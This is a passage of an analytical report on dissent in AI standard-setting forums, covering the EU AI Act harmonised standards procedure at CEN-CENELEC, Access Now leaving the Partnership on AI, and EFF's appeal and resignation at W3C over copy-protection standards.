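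The removal of the formal vote matters most to a country that likes a draft but wants one change. Suppose a charity persuades the Dutch mirror committee that the standard on bias needs a limit on wrongful rejections by recruitment software. Under the ordinary procedure, the Dutch could vote for the draft at the enquiry, ask for the limit, and vote against the final text if the working group ignored them. Under the package, their vote in favour would help publish the draft without the limit. CENELEC requires unconditional votes during the 12-week enquiry, so if they want the limit in the first edition, they have to vote against the draft.

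The shortcut therefore gives countries a reason to reject drafts they would otherwise have helped improve. If enough of them did so, the enquiry would fail and the boards would lose the time they hoped to save.

Skipping the second vote also weakens organisations that cannot vote. In slides from a CEN-CENELEC (2026) event, ETUC noted that it does not have 34 experts, one to lobby each national body. It called its right to give a formal opinion "nice to have", but with "limited teeth". With two votes, ETUC could at least use the first result to find the countries with doubts and concentrate on them before the second.

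### The protest inside JTC 21

By 23 October, soon after the boards' decision, several of the key people involved had spoken out against it, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* reports that the leaders of several AI standards asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process. According to CMS, drafters argued that the streamlined procedure was likely to seriously harm standardisation.

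These critics are hard to dismiss as obstructive, because they were responsible for finishing the standards and knew the drafts better than the boards did. A project leader may also resent being told to let a smaller group complete the work.

The concern about consensus is most persuasive for subjects such as bias, where technical choices are also value judgments. When the European Ombudsman opened her inquiry into the AI standards in September 2025, she observed that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. A few experienced drafters may well write clearer requirements than a large working group, but their experience does not entitle them to make value judgments for everyone else.

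Putting off the comments is harder to defend than using a small drafting group. If the enquiry revealed a mistake, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard with it uncorrected. Once the Commission had cited the standard, companies that followed the faulty clause would have a presumption of conformity, and many would have built their procedures around the clause by the time JTC 21 corrected it. CMS advised its clients to expect early revisions.

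JTC 21's chair responded with an implementation plan that, according to ETUC, took the experts' concerns into account. The boards do not appear to have withdrawn the package. As of early December 2026, no project leader appears to have publicly announced a resignation or an appeal over it.

### Criticism from outside

Some outsiders worried about the effect on international work. In an article for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, Peter Brown of the law firm Venable wrote that the international AI committee had paused "parallel development", in which it and JTC 21 work on the same text. He considered the small drafting group less accountable and warned that standards written without an open consensus process could conflict with World Trade Organization guidelines on trade barriers. Companies outside Europe would have to follow these standards to sell there, although their national bodies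 have no vote on them.

Some joint work continued during the pause. The enquiry on the shared logging standard was still running in December 2025, and ETUC gave its closing date as 10 February 2026. Brown also directs much of his criticism at the decision to write separate European standards instead of using international ones. Restoring the formal vote would not resolve that objection, since only European bodies take part in the vote.

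### The boards' defence

The boards replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and said they had a duty to balance timely delivery with inclusiveness and consensus. They had consulted the organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. Working groups would still see every draft before the enquiry, and the enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders.

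The Commission supported the boards. ETUC reports that Commission officials told the Copenhagen plenary in November 2025 that they would assess every requested standard before it went to enquiry. This helps the boards' case, because a draft that has passed the legal check should need fewer changes afterwards. But the Commission checks whether a draft fits the Act, and a consumer group may still object to a clause that does.

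Delay also harms people. Without standards, a small software company must work out what the Act requires without the lawyers a large company can pay for. If legislators postpone the law as well, the people it protects have to wait. A consumer advocate could reasonably prefer an imperfect standard in 2026 to a better one in 2028.

The promise that the measures were temporary looks weaker now. CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process* makes direct publication after a positive enquiry the default for European standards in every field from the first quarter of 2027. If a committee does not announce a decision within six weeks of the enquiry, the central office will publish the draft.

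The permanent rules protect objectors better than the package does in one important respect, because the committee must consider all the comments before publication and hold a formal vote if it agrees to a technical change. A charity can therefore still get a clause changed in the first edition by persuading the committee, but if it fails, the national bodies get no second vote.

### What happened to the drafts

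The first standard under the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, seems to have gone through the ordinary procedure rather than the shortcut. Working Group 2 agreed unanimously on the draft on 14 October 2025, the day the boards began their meeting, and the public enquiry closed on 22 January 2026. CEN-CENELEC's records then list a vote on formal approval that closed on 11 June. It is unclear whether the protest had anything to do with this. JTC 21 also revised the text after the enquiry, which could have been reason enough to hold the vote.

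CEN-CENELEC announced the standard's publication on 30 July. The citation took effect on 14 October, and the Commission announced it five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

The other standards have moved more slowly. The table compares the plans that ETUC reported in December 2025 with later records, including enquiry lists from the national standards bodies of Cyprus (CYS) and Serbia (ISS).

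| Standard | Plan in late 2025 | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Enquiry closes 22 January 2026 | Cited in October 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) | Enquiry opens 23 January 2026 | Unclear |
| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) | Enquiry opens 11 February 2026 | Unclear |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Draft finished by mid-December 2025 | Enquiry listed to 11 July 2026 |
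| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Comments resolved by end of January 2026 | Enquiry listed to 11 July 2026 |
| Evaluating computer vision (prEN 18281) | Comments on working draft until 17 December 2025 | On an enquiry list, dated 19 March 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Enquiry opens by February 2026 | Unclear |
| Datasets, and bias | Working drafts by early 2026 | Unclear |

CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced enquiry results for any of the unfinished standards, or published any of them without a formal vote. By early December 2026, EN 18286 was still the only standard the Commission had cited for the Act, so the boards had largely missed their own target.

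The delays in risk management and cybersecurity arose before the enquiry. Working Group 2 had to clear its backlog of reconsideration requests, and the Commission wanted so many improvements to the cybersecurity draft that the drafters rewrote it. Skipping the formal vote could not have helped with either problem. The small drafting groups did at least target the stage before the enquiry, though it is hard to tell from the public record how much time they saved.

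### Whether the postponement removed the reason for the shortcut

On 19 November 2025, about a month after the boards' decision, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until standards and other support were available, but legislators preferred fixed dates. The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) records Parliament's position of 16 June and the Council's decision of 29 June. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, the new starting dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, are 16 and 12 months later than the original ones.

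Even with the shortcut, the package would have missed the original date. The boards were aiming for the last quarter of 2026, and the first high-risk duties were due to start that August. The shortcut could only have reduced the time that companies had duties but no standards.

The timeline of EN 18286 gives a rough idea of whether there is now time for the ordinary procedure. The standard took nearly nine months to go from the end of the enquiry to citation, including revision and the formal vote. At that pace, the Commission would cite the risk management and cybersecurity standards in early April 2027, leaving companies eight months to apply them before December.

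That estimate may be optimistic, because the drafters of EN 18286 had agreed unanimously before the enquiry, while the risk management draft was more contentious. Eight months is also not much time for a company that may have to audit its existing systems, write documentation and undergo an outside assessment. Still, the postponement seems to have removed most of the justification for skipping the vote on these two standards.

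The datasets and bias standards are a harder case. If the enquiry takes 12 weeks and is followed by the same nine months, a draft would have to enter the enquiry by about 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by the day the duties start. If these drafts miss that date, JTC 21 will be under pressure to take the shortcut on perhaps the most disputed subjects.

Even then, skipping the formal vote would save little time. Since late 2026, a formal vote on a European standard has taken CEN-CENELEC's members only four weeks. For EN 18286, 20 weeks passed between the end of the enquiry and the end of the formal vote, and much of that time presumably went on answering comments and revising the text. To save more than a few weeks, JTC 21 would have to put off answering comments, which is what the objectors had most reason to fear. A better compromise would be to set a short deadline for answering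 comments and then hold the four-week vote. JTC 21 had already adopted strict time limits for comments in its November 2025 calendar.

### If the Commission wrote the rules itself

Article 41 of the AI Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" if, for example, CEN and CENELEC miss their deadline or their standards do not deal adequately with fundamental rights. It can do so only for requirements that no cited standard covers, and only if it does not expect to cite one within a reasonable time. A company that follows the specifications gets a presumption of conformity, as it would from following a harmonised standard.

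This would remove company engineers and civil society experts as drafters and take away the national standards bodies' votes. Commission officials would write the text instead, and representatives of the member states would vote on it. The Commission would have to consult the Advisory Forum, which still had no announced members in April 2026.

A charity that cannot afford a seat in JTC 21 might prefer this, since it could respond to a public consultation and request the Commission's documents under EU law. But ANEC and ETUC, which already have experts in the working groups, would no longer help draft the text and could only comment on it. Large companies would lose the most seats, though they could still lobby the Commission directly and might get separate workshops, as developers did for the code of practice.

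The European Commission told the Ombudswoman that it had enough in-house expertise to review the standards, but writing them is a bigger job. The Commission would need outside engineers, many of whom work for the companies whose influence critics want to limit. Writing the standards itself might also take the Commission longer than letting JTC 21 finish.

Common specifications therefore make more sense for a single requirement on which JTC 21 has failed than for all of them. Bias might become such a case. Deciding how much unequal treatment the law tolerates is closer to legislation than to engineering, and member states' governments can at least be held responsible for their votes. The Commission could publish each draft, as it did with the code, and give every group the same access to the people writing it.

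The Commission had no plans for common specifications in February 2026 and said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps instead. Guidance is quicker to write, but it gives companies no presumption of conformity, so they would still want JTC 21 to finish its standards.

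## What a member who disagrees can do

A member who cannot accept a text can oppose it in at least seven ways, which the table lists from mildest to strongest. A forum usually has to deal with a comment, a negative vote or an appeal, because its rules provide for them. It can ignore a public letter, a refusal to adopt the text or a resignation, so these work only if they embarrass the forum or deprive it of something it needs.

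| Route | Who can use it | Main cost to the member | What the body must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded comment | Any participant, including liaison organisations | Time to read the draft and propose wording | Respond, in formal standards bodies |
| Negative vote | National bodies at ISO and CEN, individual members elsewhere | Persuading a mirror committee and justifying the vote | Try to resolve the objection |
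| Minority statement | Members of the few bodies that allow one | Little, beyond admitting defeat | Publish it |
| Formal appeal | National bodies at ISO, individual members elsewhere | Months of preparation, and finding allies | Give a ruling or hold a vote |
| Public letter | Any member free to speak publicly | Goodwill inside the forum | Nothing |
| Refusal to adopt | Organisations that would have to apply the text | Proving by other means that they act responsibly | Nothing |
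| Resignation | Any member | The seat and early sight of drafts | Nothing |

### Comments, votes and minority statements

Commenting on a draft takes little effort and probably has the best record of success. For example, developers' comments on the first draft of the EU's code of practice led to a narrower duty to bring in outside testers. But a comment has to reach the drafters while they can still change the text.

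An objection that cannot block a text carries less weight than a negative vote, but it may still force the other side to talk. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the web's technical standards, gives each member organisation a vote. When EFF, the digital rights group, objected to extending the mandate of a group working on copy protection, W3C set up a task force that spent several months on EFF's proposed compromise, which was not adopted.

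A minority statement lets readers of the text find the disagreement. The footnote on long-term risks in the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines served roughly this purpose. W3C has more developed rules, which require it to publish every formal objection to a public document, even if the objector withdraws it. If mediation fails, W3C's staff write a report that should present both sides fairly, and participants who think it unfair may write up their own view.

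### Appeals

At ISO, national bodies hold the right of appeal. ISO's technical management board hears appeals over project proposals and over drafts at each later stage, and ISO/IEC allow a further appeal against the board's decisions. A charity on a mirror committee therefore has to persuade its national body to appeal, and that body may have just outvoted it.

A W3C member can object to a decision directly. If the staff cannot find a compromise, a council drawn mainly from W3C's two elected boards upholds or overrules the objection and publishes its reasons. The objector has to make the case, since W3C does not expect the council to research a vague claim that something is "bad for privacy". This limits the council's workload but favours members with the resources to collect evidence.

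By July 2026, W3C had listed ten formal cases and expressly upheld the objection in only one, about whether a tool that lets websites make a phone vibrate should be classed as obsolete. That record probably understates the value of objecting, because the council never sees the disputes that the staff settle. Still, the procedure takes a lot of work, and a participant in a W3C process meeting called it "expensive" (W3C, *Minutes*, 2025). Since August 2025, W3C has had an extra phase for fixing small problems in a group's proposed mandate before they become formal objections (W3C, 2025).

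### Public letters and refusals

A member that writes a public letter keeps its seat and can still comment on drafts. A protest is more effective when the member has powerful allies. Civil society's letters about the EU's code probably achieved more than the JTC 21 project leaders' protest over the shortened procedure, because legislators were making the same complaint about the code.

Some members are not free to write such letters. NIST's consortium requires its members to clear op-eds with the agency, and W3C keeps discussions among its members' representatives confidential. Members should read a forum's terms before joining, because the terms may rule out a useful form of protest.

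Refusing to adopt a text, as Meta did with the EU's code, is mainly an option for companies. Threatening to refuse is most effective during drafting, when a convener still wants every large developer to adopt the text. Once a company's rivals have adopted it, that company is the only one that has to explain why it did not.

A member that resigns frees its staff for other work and takes its name off texts it cannot support, but it can resign only once. Threatening to leave can achieve more, and two academics got a section of the EU's 2019 guidelines reduced to a footnote by doing so. Reporters Without Borders and the privacy advocates who walked out of the American facial recognition talks do not seem to have won much by leaving.

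### Access Now leaves the Partnership on AI

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on AI (PAI) in October 2020, about a year after joining. It had hoped to help write policies that companies could use every day, and to create and enforce ways of holding them accountable for harm to human rights. When it joined, it already thought that ethical principles were only a first step and that binding rules had to follow. It also knew that a group with mixed membership could drop strong demands, because one of its staff, Fanny Hidvegi, sat on the EU's expert group, which had just dropped its list of red lines.

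In its resignation letter, Access Now gave three main reasons:

- Civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" within PAI.
- PAI had not changed the attitude of its member companies or got them to consult civil society systematically.
- Members disagreed so deeply that PAI's publications were of little use to an organisation that wanted red lines and a ban on mass surveillance with facial recognition.

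Access Now added that the pandemic and that year's reckoning over racial justice had made the risks more urgent, and that it wanted to work where it would have the most impact. It also said it had learned from the other members.

VentureBeat (2020) reported that more than half of PAI's 100 or so members were nonprofits, civic groups or human rights groups, so the complaint about civil society's role was not that it had too few members. PAI had published an educational resource on facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. Several members, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and EFF, had led or supported bans on it, while Amazon and Microsoft were among its best-known sellers.

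PAI's executive director, Terah Lyons, replied that building consensus among such different members takes time. PAI had run programmes for only two years, and she expected its work with technology companies to produce results over the following year. As early evidence, she said Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a PAI project on detecting deepfakes. She also said that PAI's work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but declined to name them. On facial recognition, she said PAI decided case by case where it could have the most impact.

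Lyons's reply fairly answers the complaint that companies had not changed, since two years is a short time to change a large company. But outsiders could not check most of her evidence. Amazon and Microsoft had suspended sales of facial recognition to the police that June, but they did so during mass protests, and Lyons did not cite it as PAI's achievement. Her reply is weaker on the ban, because the members disagreed over whether the police should have the technology at all, and more meetings would not necessarily have brought them closer. PAI could take a firm line on some subjects, and had opposed the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial.

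### How PAI is run and funded

PAI's rules do not give companies formal control. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* says the board must have equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofits. The board approves new members and the overall research strategy, but not individual projects' conclusions. After Access Now left, PAI changed its bylaws to expand the board to 18 seats over three years and open the company seats to firms other than the founders, according to Partnership on AI's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*. The head of the ACLU's Massachusetts branch chaired the search committee for the new directors.

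In its 2025 report, Partnership on AI (PAI) said that 53% of its revenue came from companies and 47% from philanthropy. Member companies contribute every year, and PAI treats its main corporate funding as general support that donors cannot tie to a project. A company cannot pay for a particular report, but it can stop giving if it dislikes several of them. Partnership on AI's *Form 990 (2024)* (2026), its tax return, shows revenue of about $9.0 million in 2024. In 2023, PAI took in $6.5 million and spent $1.5 million more than that. Losing a large corporate donor would therefore hurt its budget far more than Access Now's departure could.

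Staff at the Partnership on AI (PAI) write its policy papers, and in 2020 they rarely disclosed which members had contributed. Small steering committees of invited members and outside experts advise on each programme, and other people take part through workshops. PAI's *How We Work* mentions no vote of the members on what it publishes. A member who disagrees with a paper therefore cannot vote against it, and can only comment, criticise it publicly or resign.

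When PAI chooses its subjects, it also considers whether members are committed to the work, for instance by funding it, and whether they might adopt the resulting recommendations. These are sensible tests for practical guidance, but a ban on something that members sell would do badly on them. Equal seats on the board would not change that, because the difficulty arises when subjects are chosen.

### PAI after the resignation

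Access Now's departure did not lead to a mass departure of members. When Partnership on AI announced ten new members, including South Korea's AI safety institute and the child protection group Thorn, it counted more than 140 organisations in 17 countries. Its 2025 report still lists some persistent critics of the technology industry as partners, including the ACLU and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. But the list does not include EFF, Amnesty International or Human Rights Watch, which VentureBeat named as members in 2020. They may have left in protest, or decided that their staff's time was better spent on other work.

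PAI's growth shows that many organisations find membership worthwhile, but Access Now's complaint was about how companies behave. PAI's work on AI-generated media is more relevant to that complaint. Eighteen supporters of its guidelines on the subject, including Google, submitted case studies for PAI to analyse. This is the kind of slow progress Lyons had predicted, though the guidelines are voluntary and the account is PAI's own.

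The ACLU's continued membership also suggests that Access Now did not have to leave in order to campaign for a ban. By leaving, it mostly gained time, and it no longer had to lend its name to a forum it thought was achieving little. Those may be good enough reasons for an organisation with few staff to leave.

### The World Wide Web Consortium and copy protection

At W3C, EFF had a vote and a right of appeal, which PAI's members lack. The dispute concerned Encrypted Media Extensions, a standard that lets web browsers work with separate decryption software to play copy-protected video. Laws such as the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbid bypassing copy protection, even for otherwise lawful purposes. EFF feared that companies would use these laws against researchers who found security flaws or programmers who adapted films for disabled people.

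EFF first opposed the project outright, then offered to drop its opposition if W3C's members promised to invoke those laws only alongside another legal claim, such as copyright infringement. EFF said this compromise had influential supporters outside W3C, including UNESCO and the Internet Archive, but W3C reported that a large majority of its members did not want the promise as written. When EFF raised it in the working group, the chair, who worked for Microsoft, ruled it outside the group's mandate. W3C proposed a separate group to discuss policy, but EFF complained that it could not bind anyone and would report long after the standard was finished.

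Members kept objecting. In early 2017 Le Hégaret (2017), a W3C manager, counted about 23 objections to another extension of the working group's mandate. On 6 July 2017 W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, nevertheless approved the standard. W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* (2017) sets out his answers to seven objections:

| Objection | Director's answer |
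|---|---|
| Users lack protection | Asked the editors to bring the security and privacy rules together and clarify them |
| Free software projects will struggle to support the standard | Considered this answered, partly because no browser has to use the standard |
| The standard does not define the decryption software | Overruled for the first version, but left open for later ones |
| Members have made no promise about copy-protection laws | Overruled, because members had not agreed on one |
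| People will find it harder to adapt video for disabled users | Found the standard better than the alternatives, and had one section clarified |
| New companies will struggle to enter the market | Considered this answered |
| Libraries will find it harder to archive video | Agreed with the concern, but ruled it out of scope |

EFF then filed the first appeal against the director in W3C's history. EFF (2017) argued that the benefits he claimed for the standard depended on the promise he had declined to require. For example, nobody can be sure that a browser protects people's privacy if researchers risk a lawsuit for testing it. EFF wanted W3C to ask its members whether to negotiate the promise before publishing the standard.

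More than 5% of the members supported the appeal, enough to force a vote. But W3C's head of communications announced that members would vote on the director's decision, not on EFF's question (Mercier, 2017). A member that wanted both the standard and the promise therefore had to choose between them. W3C committed only to discussing what to do next if the members rejected the decision.

The vote closed in mid-September with 108 members in favour of the decision, 57 against and 20 abstaining, according to W3C (2017). Fewer than half of W3C's more than 400 members took part. Excluding abstentions, 65.5% were in favour and 34.5% against. An ISO draft with the same split among voting countries would have failed both of ISO's tests, which require at least two-thirds in favour and no more than a quarter against. W3C published the standard on 18 September, and EFF resigned the same day.

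Berners-Lee's main defence, in W3C's *On EME in HTML5* (2017), was that W3C "does not have any power to forbid anything". Film companies would protect their videos anyway, and he thought viewers were safer if the browser handled the protection. This is a good argument against refusing to write a standard, but EFF had stopped asking W3C to refuse. It wanted W3C to attach a condition to its own standard, which W3C had the power to do. The condition might still have achieved little, because almost all browsers had adopted the technology before the vote, and companies that disliked the condition could have kept using the technology without W3C's approval.

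W3C's chief executive, Jeff Jaffe, acknowledged in *Reflections on the EME debate* that the critics had improved the standard's security, privacy and accessibility. W3C also recommended that companies not use copy-protection laws against security and privacy researchers, though the recommendation is not binding. EFF won these concessions while it was a member. It does not seem to have won more by resigning, and it gave up its vote on W3C's later standards.

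W3C has since had its council decide formal objections, though not because of EFF. W3C says it needed a way to decide them once it no longer had a director.

### What the convener can do next

A convener that cannot resolve an objection can publish it, reopen the text, split the text or proceed. The earlier voting example, in which two charities wanted a limit on wrongful rejections by recruitment software, can illustrate each choice.

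**Publishing the objection** takes a few pages and some of the convener's staff time. It may also draw unwelcome attention to the objectors or make the text look weaker. To reduce that attention, W3C's guidance recommends releasing all the objections to a decision together, so that journalists don't single out one member, and removing names from minor objections. The charities would still get no limit, but employers would know that the draft lacks one. A convener can publish objections whatever else it decides, so it has little excuse not to.

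**Reopening the text** is the only choice that could give the charities what they want in the first edition. It can take months, as the revision of EN 18286 did. The convener can also lose other people's agreement, since some developers may have accepted the draft because it had no limit. W3C therefore requires a working group to check that nobody objects to a revised text before treating an objection as resolved. Reopening is easiest to justify when the objector has found a mistake or can offer wording that the others might accept.

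**Splitting the text** lets members adopt what they agree on. The committee could publish the clauses on testing and record-keeping now and start a separate project on the limit. xAI, for example, signed the safety chapter of the EU's code while rejecting the other two. But the charities would lose their leverage, because companies that already had the part they wanted would be in no hurry to finish the rest. The convener should set a date and name a drafter for the second part before publishing the first. Splitting also works badly when one part depends on the other. EFF argued that the browser standard would not be safe without the promise, so a separate policy group could not satisfy EFF.

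**Proceeding** takes the least time, and sometimes it is right, since no single member should have a veto. But the objectors may leave, and the text may lose some credibility with the people they represent. With a harmonised standard, the charities could also seek a formal objection after adoption, which might take longer than reopening the draft would have. A convener that proceeds should at least answer each objection in writing, as Berners-Lee did. EFF still left W3C, but outsiders could see which objections had changed the standard and why he rejected the others.

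## Telling the causes of dissent apart

A convener who wants to answer an objection needs to know what caused it. A travel grant won't satisfy a charity that attended every meeting and lost the argument, and a better clause won't satisfy one that no longer wants its name next to another member's. There are at least six possible explanations:

- The member had too little time or money to take part properly.
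- The forum's scope excluded the question that mattered to the member.
- The member argued for different terms and lost.
- The forum broke or changed its procedure.
- The member did not want to lend its name to what other members were doing.
- The text, or the forum itself, threatened the member's business.

Members often give several of these reasons at once and may leave out the most important one. But outsiders can sometimes check what a member did before it objected, who else objected, and what would have changed its mind. Suppose again that a charity rejects a recruitment software standard that sets no limit on wrongful rejections. The charity's behaviour should differ depending on the cause.

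### Too little time or money

If the charity lacked resources, its record should show missed meetings and late comments. Small software companies should also be complaining about the cost of taking part, even if they want a looser text, because they too struggle to pay for an expert's time. If only opponents of the text complain about the cost, something else is probably bothering them too.

Several recent studies find the same unequal resources that Gornet found at JTC 21. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) lists small businesses among those who struggle to keep contributing, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that some academics and charities don't know they could take part. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), staff from big technology companies attend for up to 80 hours a week. This is presumably a team's combined time, which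 would be ten times the hours of a charity employee who spends one day a week on a committee.

These studies are less independent of each other than they look. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space* cites a 2019 work to support its description, two years before JTC 21 existed. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* gives a figure for corporate membership close to the campaign group's count that Euronews reported. That count comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), for which the group interviewed more than ten people active in the field and analysed social media and public documents. The inequality is real, but none of this work measures how often it leads a member to reject a text.

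We can roughly test whether a member dissents for lack of money by seeing whether it objects less once funded. The consumer organisation ANEC used a grant from the European AI & Society Fund to set up a task force of nine experts from eight countries, who first met in April 2025 and received training in AI standardisation, according to its *Ongoing and past projects*. ANEC later seemed content with EN 18286, as we would expect if money had been the main obstacle. But it had worked on that standard from the beginning, so the grant can't fully explain why it seemed content.

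Complaints about "barriers" also cover several different problems. In an earlier study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, most experts said that prohibitive barriers kept civil society from participating meaningfully in JTC 21. They named the time commitment, the opacity and complexity of the process, and the dominance of industry voices. More money would help with the first problem and perhaps the second, but a well-funded charity could still be outnumbered.

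### A question outside the scope

If the charity dissented over scope, it may not object to the clauses in the text. The record should show that the chair declined to discuss the charity's proposal, so the committee never judged its merits. The charity should also be willing to work with another forum whose mandate covers the question.

This can be hard to distinguish from losing an argument, because some limits on scope come from general drafting rules. According to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, the guidelines of the international and European standards organisations prohibit standards from addressing legal compliance, to avoid creating barriers to trade. If an equality body asked a committee to specify when unequal rejection rates become unlawful discrimination, the chair could refuse even if every member agreed with the equality body's answer. The equality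 body might then think it had lost the argument to the companies.

### Losing the argument

A charity that lost on substance will usually have proposed specific wording that the committee considered and rejected. Its objection should be narrow, and it should accept the text if the committee adds the limit it wanted. Losing doesn't prove that anyone behaved badly, since members who want opposite things can't all win. It is more worrying if the same members keep losing.

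In *The New Global Rulers*, the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied who tends to win at ISO, IEC and the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes rules for companies' financial reports. These bodies keep few records that outsiders can use, so Büthe and Mattli surveyed more than 2,000 firms in several countries and industries and conducted over 200 interviews.

*The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) reports that a country's economic power did not determine its influence over international standards. It mattered more whether the country's firms heard about new projects early and presented a common position. American institutions supported this well in financial reporting but badly in product standards, and European institutions did the reverse. American interests therefore tended to win in financial reporting and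 European interests in product standards. The United States was equally rich in both cases, so wealth alone can't explain the results.

This helps distinguish dissent caused by losing an argument from dissent caused by a lack of resources. A well-funded member can still lose if it arrives late or its allies want different things. Rightsholders had some powerful organisations on their side during the drafting of the EU's code of practice, but they could not agree on a replacement for robots.txt, and the chairs kept it.

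Büthe and Mattli surveyed firms, though, so their results mostly concern contests between businesses in different countries. The results may not apply to a charity that opposes companies in its own country. The single voice that makes that country influential abroad may come from outvoting the charity at home.

### A breach of procedure

A breach of procedure should anger even members who like the text. They should complain soon after the breach, cite a rule or an established practice, and keep complaining even if the committee offers them a better clause. The leaders of the JTC 21 projects fit this description fairly well, since they objected to the shortened procedure within about a week and were responsible for the drafts it was meant to speed up.

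When only the members who lost a decision complain about procedure, their defeat is probably part of the reason. They may still be right, because people look more closely at the rules after losing and may notice a real breach that the winners had no reason to look for. An outsider should therefore check the alleged breach separately from the motives of whoever reported it.

Some facts look suspicious without being breaches. Corporate Europe Observatory asked whether Microsoft had a conflict of interest because JTC 21 held a plenary in its Dublin office. The European Commission replied that a different national standards body hosts each plenary and can choose the venue, and that the next one took place at a university in Bath. That reasonably answers the question about the venue, but it doesn't show how much influence Microsoft had on the drafts.

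### Refusing to lend one's name

The best-known theory of why members leave comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that people who are dissatisfied with a group can leave it ("exit") or try to change it from within ("voice"), and that loyalty makes them more likely to stay and complain. Hirschman reasoned from examples rather than surveying members, so researchers can use his theory to decide what to look for but not to estimate how common each response is.

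Complaining is often harder than leaving, because it usually takes more time and effort, and sometimes money. Leaving can also improve a group by signalling that something is wrong. Tufts University's summary of the book *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* includes another reason to leave, which is that the member stops being complicit in what the group does.

If complicity is the cause, the charity's complaints should be about what other members do outside the forum rather than the wording of any draft, and only a change in their conduct should persuade it to stay. It might also leave when no vote is approaching. A member that lost an argument is more likely to leave just after the decision, as EFF did when W3C published the copy protection standard. EFF had first tried to change the outcome through its vote and its right of appeal.

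Hirschman's theory needs some adjustment for standards bodies. A dissatisfied customer can leave a shop and stop using its products, but a charity that leaves a standards committee can't protect job applicants from software that follows the standard. Hirschman recognised this difficulty with public goods such as schools, since parents who choose a private school still live among people educated in state schools. The charity has more reason than a customer to stay and argue, so its resignation is a stronger sign that it has given up on the committee.

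Whether it should give up depends partly on what such forums can achieve. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) is the broadest review of the subject cited here. Over a decade, the organisation examined 40 multi-stakeholder initiatives that set standards affecting human rights and had some way of checking whether members complied. They included the kind of body behind "ethical" or "sustainable" labels on chocolate or tuna. The reviewers looked at what the standards covered, how the initiatives checked compliance and handled complaints, and what evidence there was of any effect.

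The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs* concludes that "this grand experiment has failed". It argues that multi-stakeholder initiatives (MSIs) did not hold companies accountable, protect people from abuses or help victims obtain a remedy. But it accepts that the initiatives can be important places for learning, dialogue and building trust.

This may explain why two reasonable organisations could make opposite decisions about the Partnership on AI. Access Now wanted accountability and left. The ACLU may have stayed because it found contact with companies useful, though its reasons are not public. Most voluntary AI forums have weaker ways of checking compliance than the initiatives in the review, so they probably do no better at holding members accountable.

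The review's verdict is open to challenge. "Time to bury MSIs? Not so fast", a reply published by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, noted that the pandemic and the Black Lives Matter movement had exposed serious weaknesses in national and global governance. Those weaknesses matter because governments would have to do much of the work if the forums closed. An initiative that protects people badly could still be better than a government that doesn't try, and a review of 40 initiatives can't easily show what would have happened without them.

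The case for these forums is stronger when the goal is a common rule. Büthe and Mattli report that once the leading private body in a field adopts a standard, it becomes the global rule, and that ISO and IEC together produce 85% of international product standards. People who work on AI standards also tend to think the international organisations have robust procedures and produce influential texts, though they see difficulties with value-laden subjects such as fairness. A software company that mainly wants one set of requirements for every market may therefore be satisfied with the same committee that disappoints the charity.

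### Commercial interest

Commercial interest is the more likely cause when companies with similar products take the same position, companies with different products take the opposite one, and the objections concentrate on the clauses that would cost them most. The best evidence would be a company that changed its position when its business changed. If a supplier opposed the limit on wrongful rejections until its software could meet it, and then asked for the limit to be compulsory, its earlier worries about the science would look less sincere.

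A company's choice of committees can also reveal an interest. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) analysed participation in W3C and found that a few organisations, sectors and countries account for much of it, although the membership is diverse. Organisations in advertising groups often took part in privacy groups too, which the study links to the industry's dependence on users' data. The study covers only attendance, not what the companies argued for, but a privacy advocate would still want to know which other organisations took part.

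Cohere's attack on the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning shows how hard it can be to tell the causes of dissent apart. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Aidan Gomez cites as one precedent a 1985 European exemption from competition rules, which carmakers obtained by arguing that they needed control over who was qualified to sell and service their vehicles. He also mentions that Cohere's systems run inside banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries. The company could lose customers if larger rivals wrote strict rules, so he is warning about a kind of harm that it might suffer itself.

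Cohere has signed other texts, but an offer of a seat from the three companies would be a better test. If Cohere then dropped its objection while civil society still had no seat, we could infer that it had cared more about its own exclusion than about the public's. Having an interest in the outcome doesn't make an objection wrong, and the companies that a rule would hurt are often the first to find its mistakes.

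### The signs applied

| Case | Best-fitting cause | Main sign | What else fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy advocates, US facial recognition talks (2015) | Lost argument | Industry refused opt-in consent in every concrete situation | Little else |
| Thomas Metzinger, EU expert group (2019) | Lost argument | The group removed his red lines | Others' conduct, since he accused companies of delaying laws |
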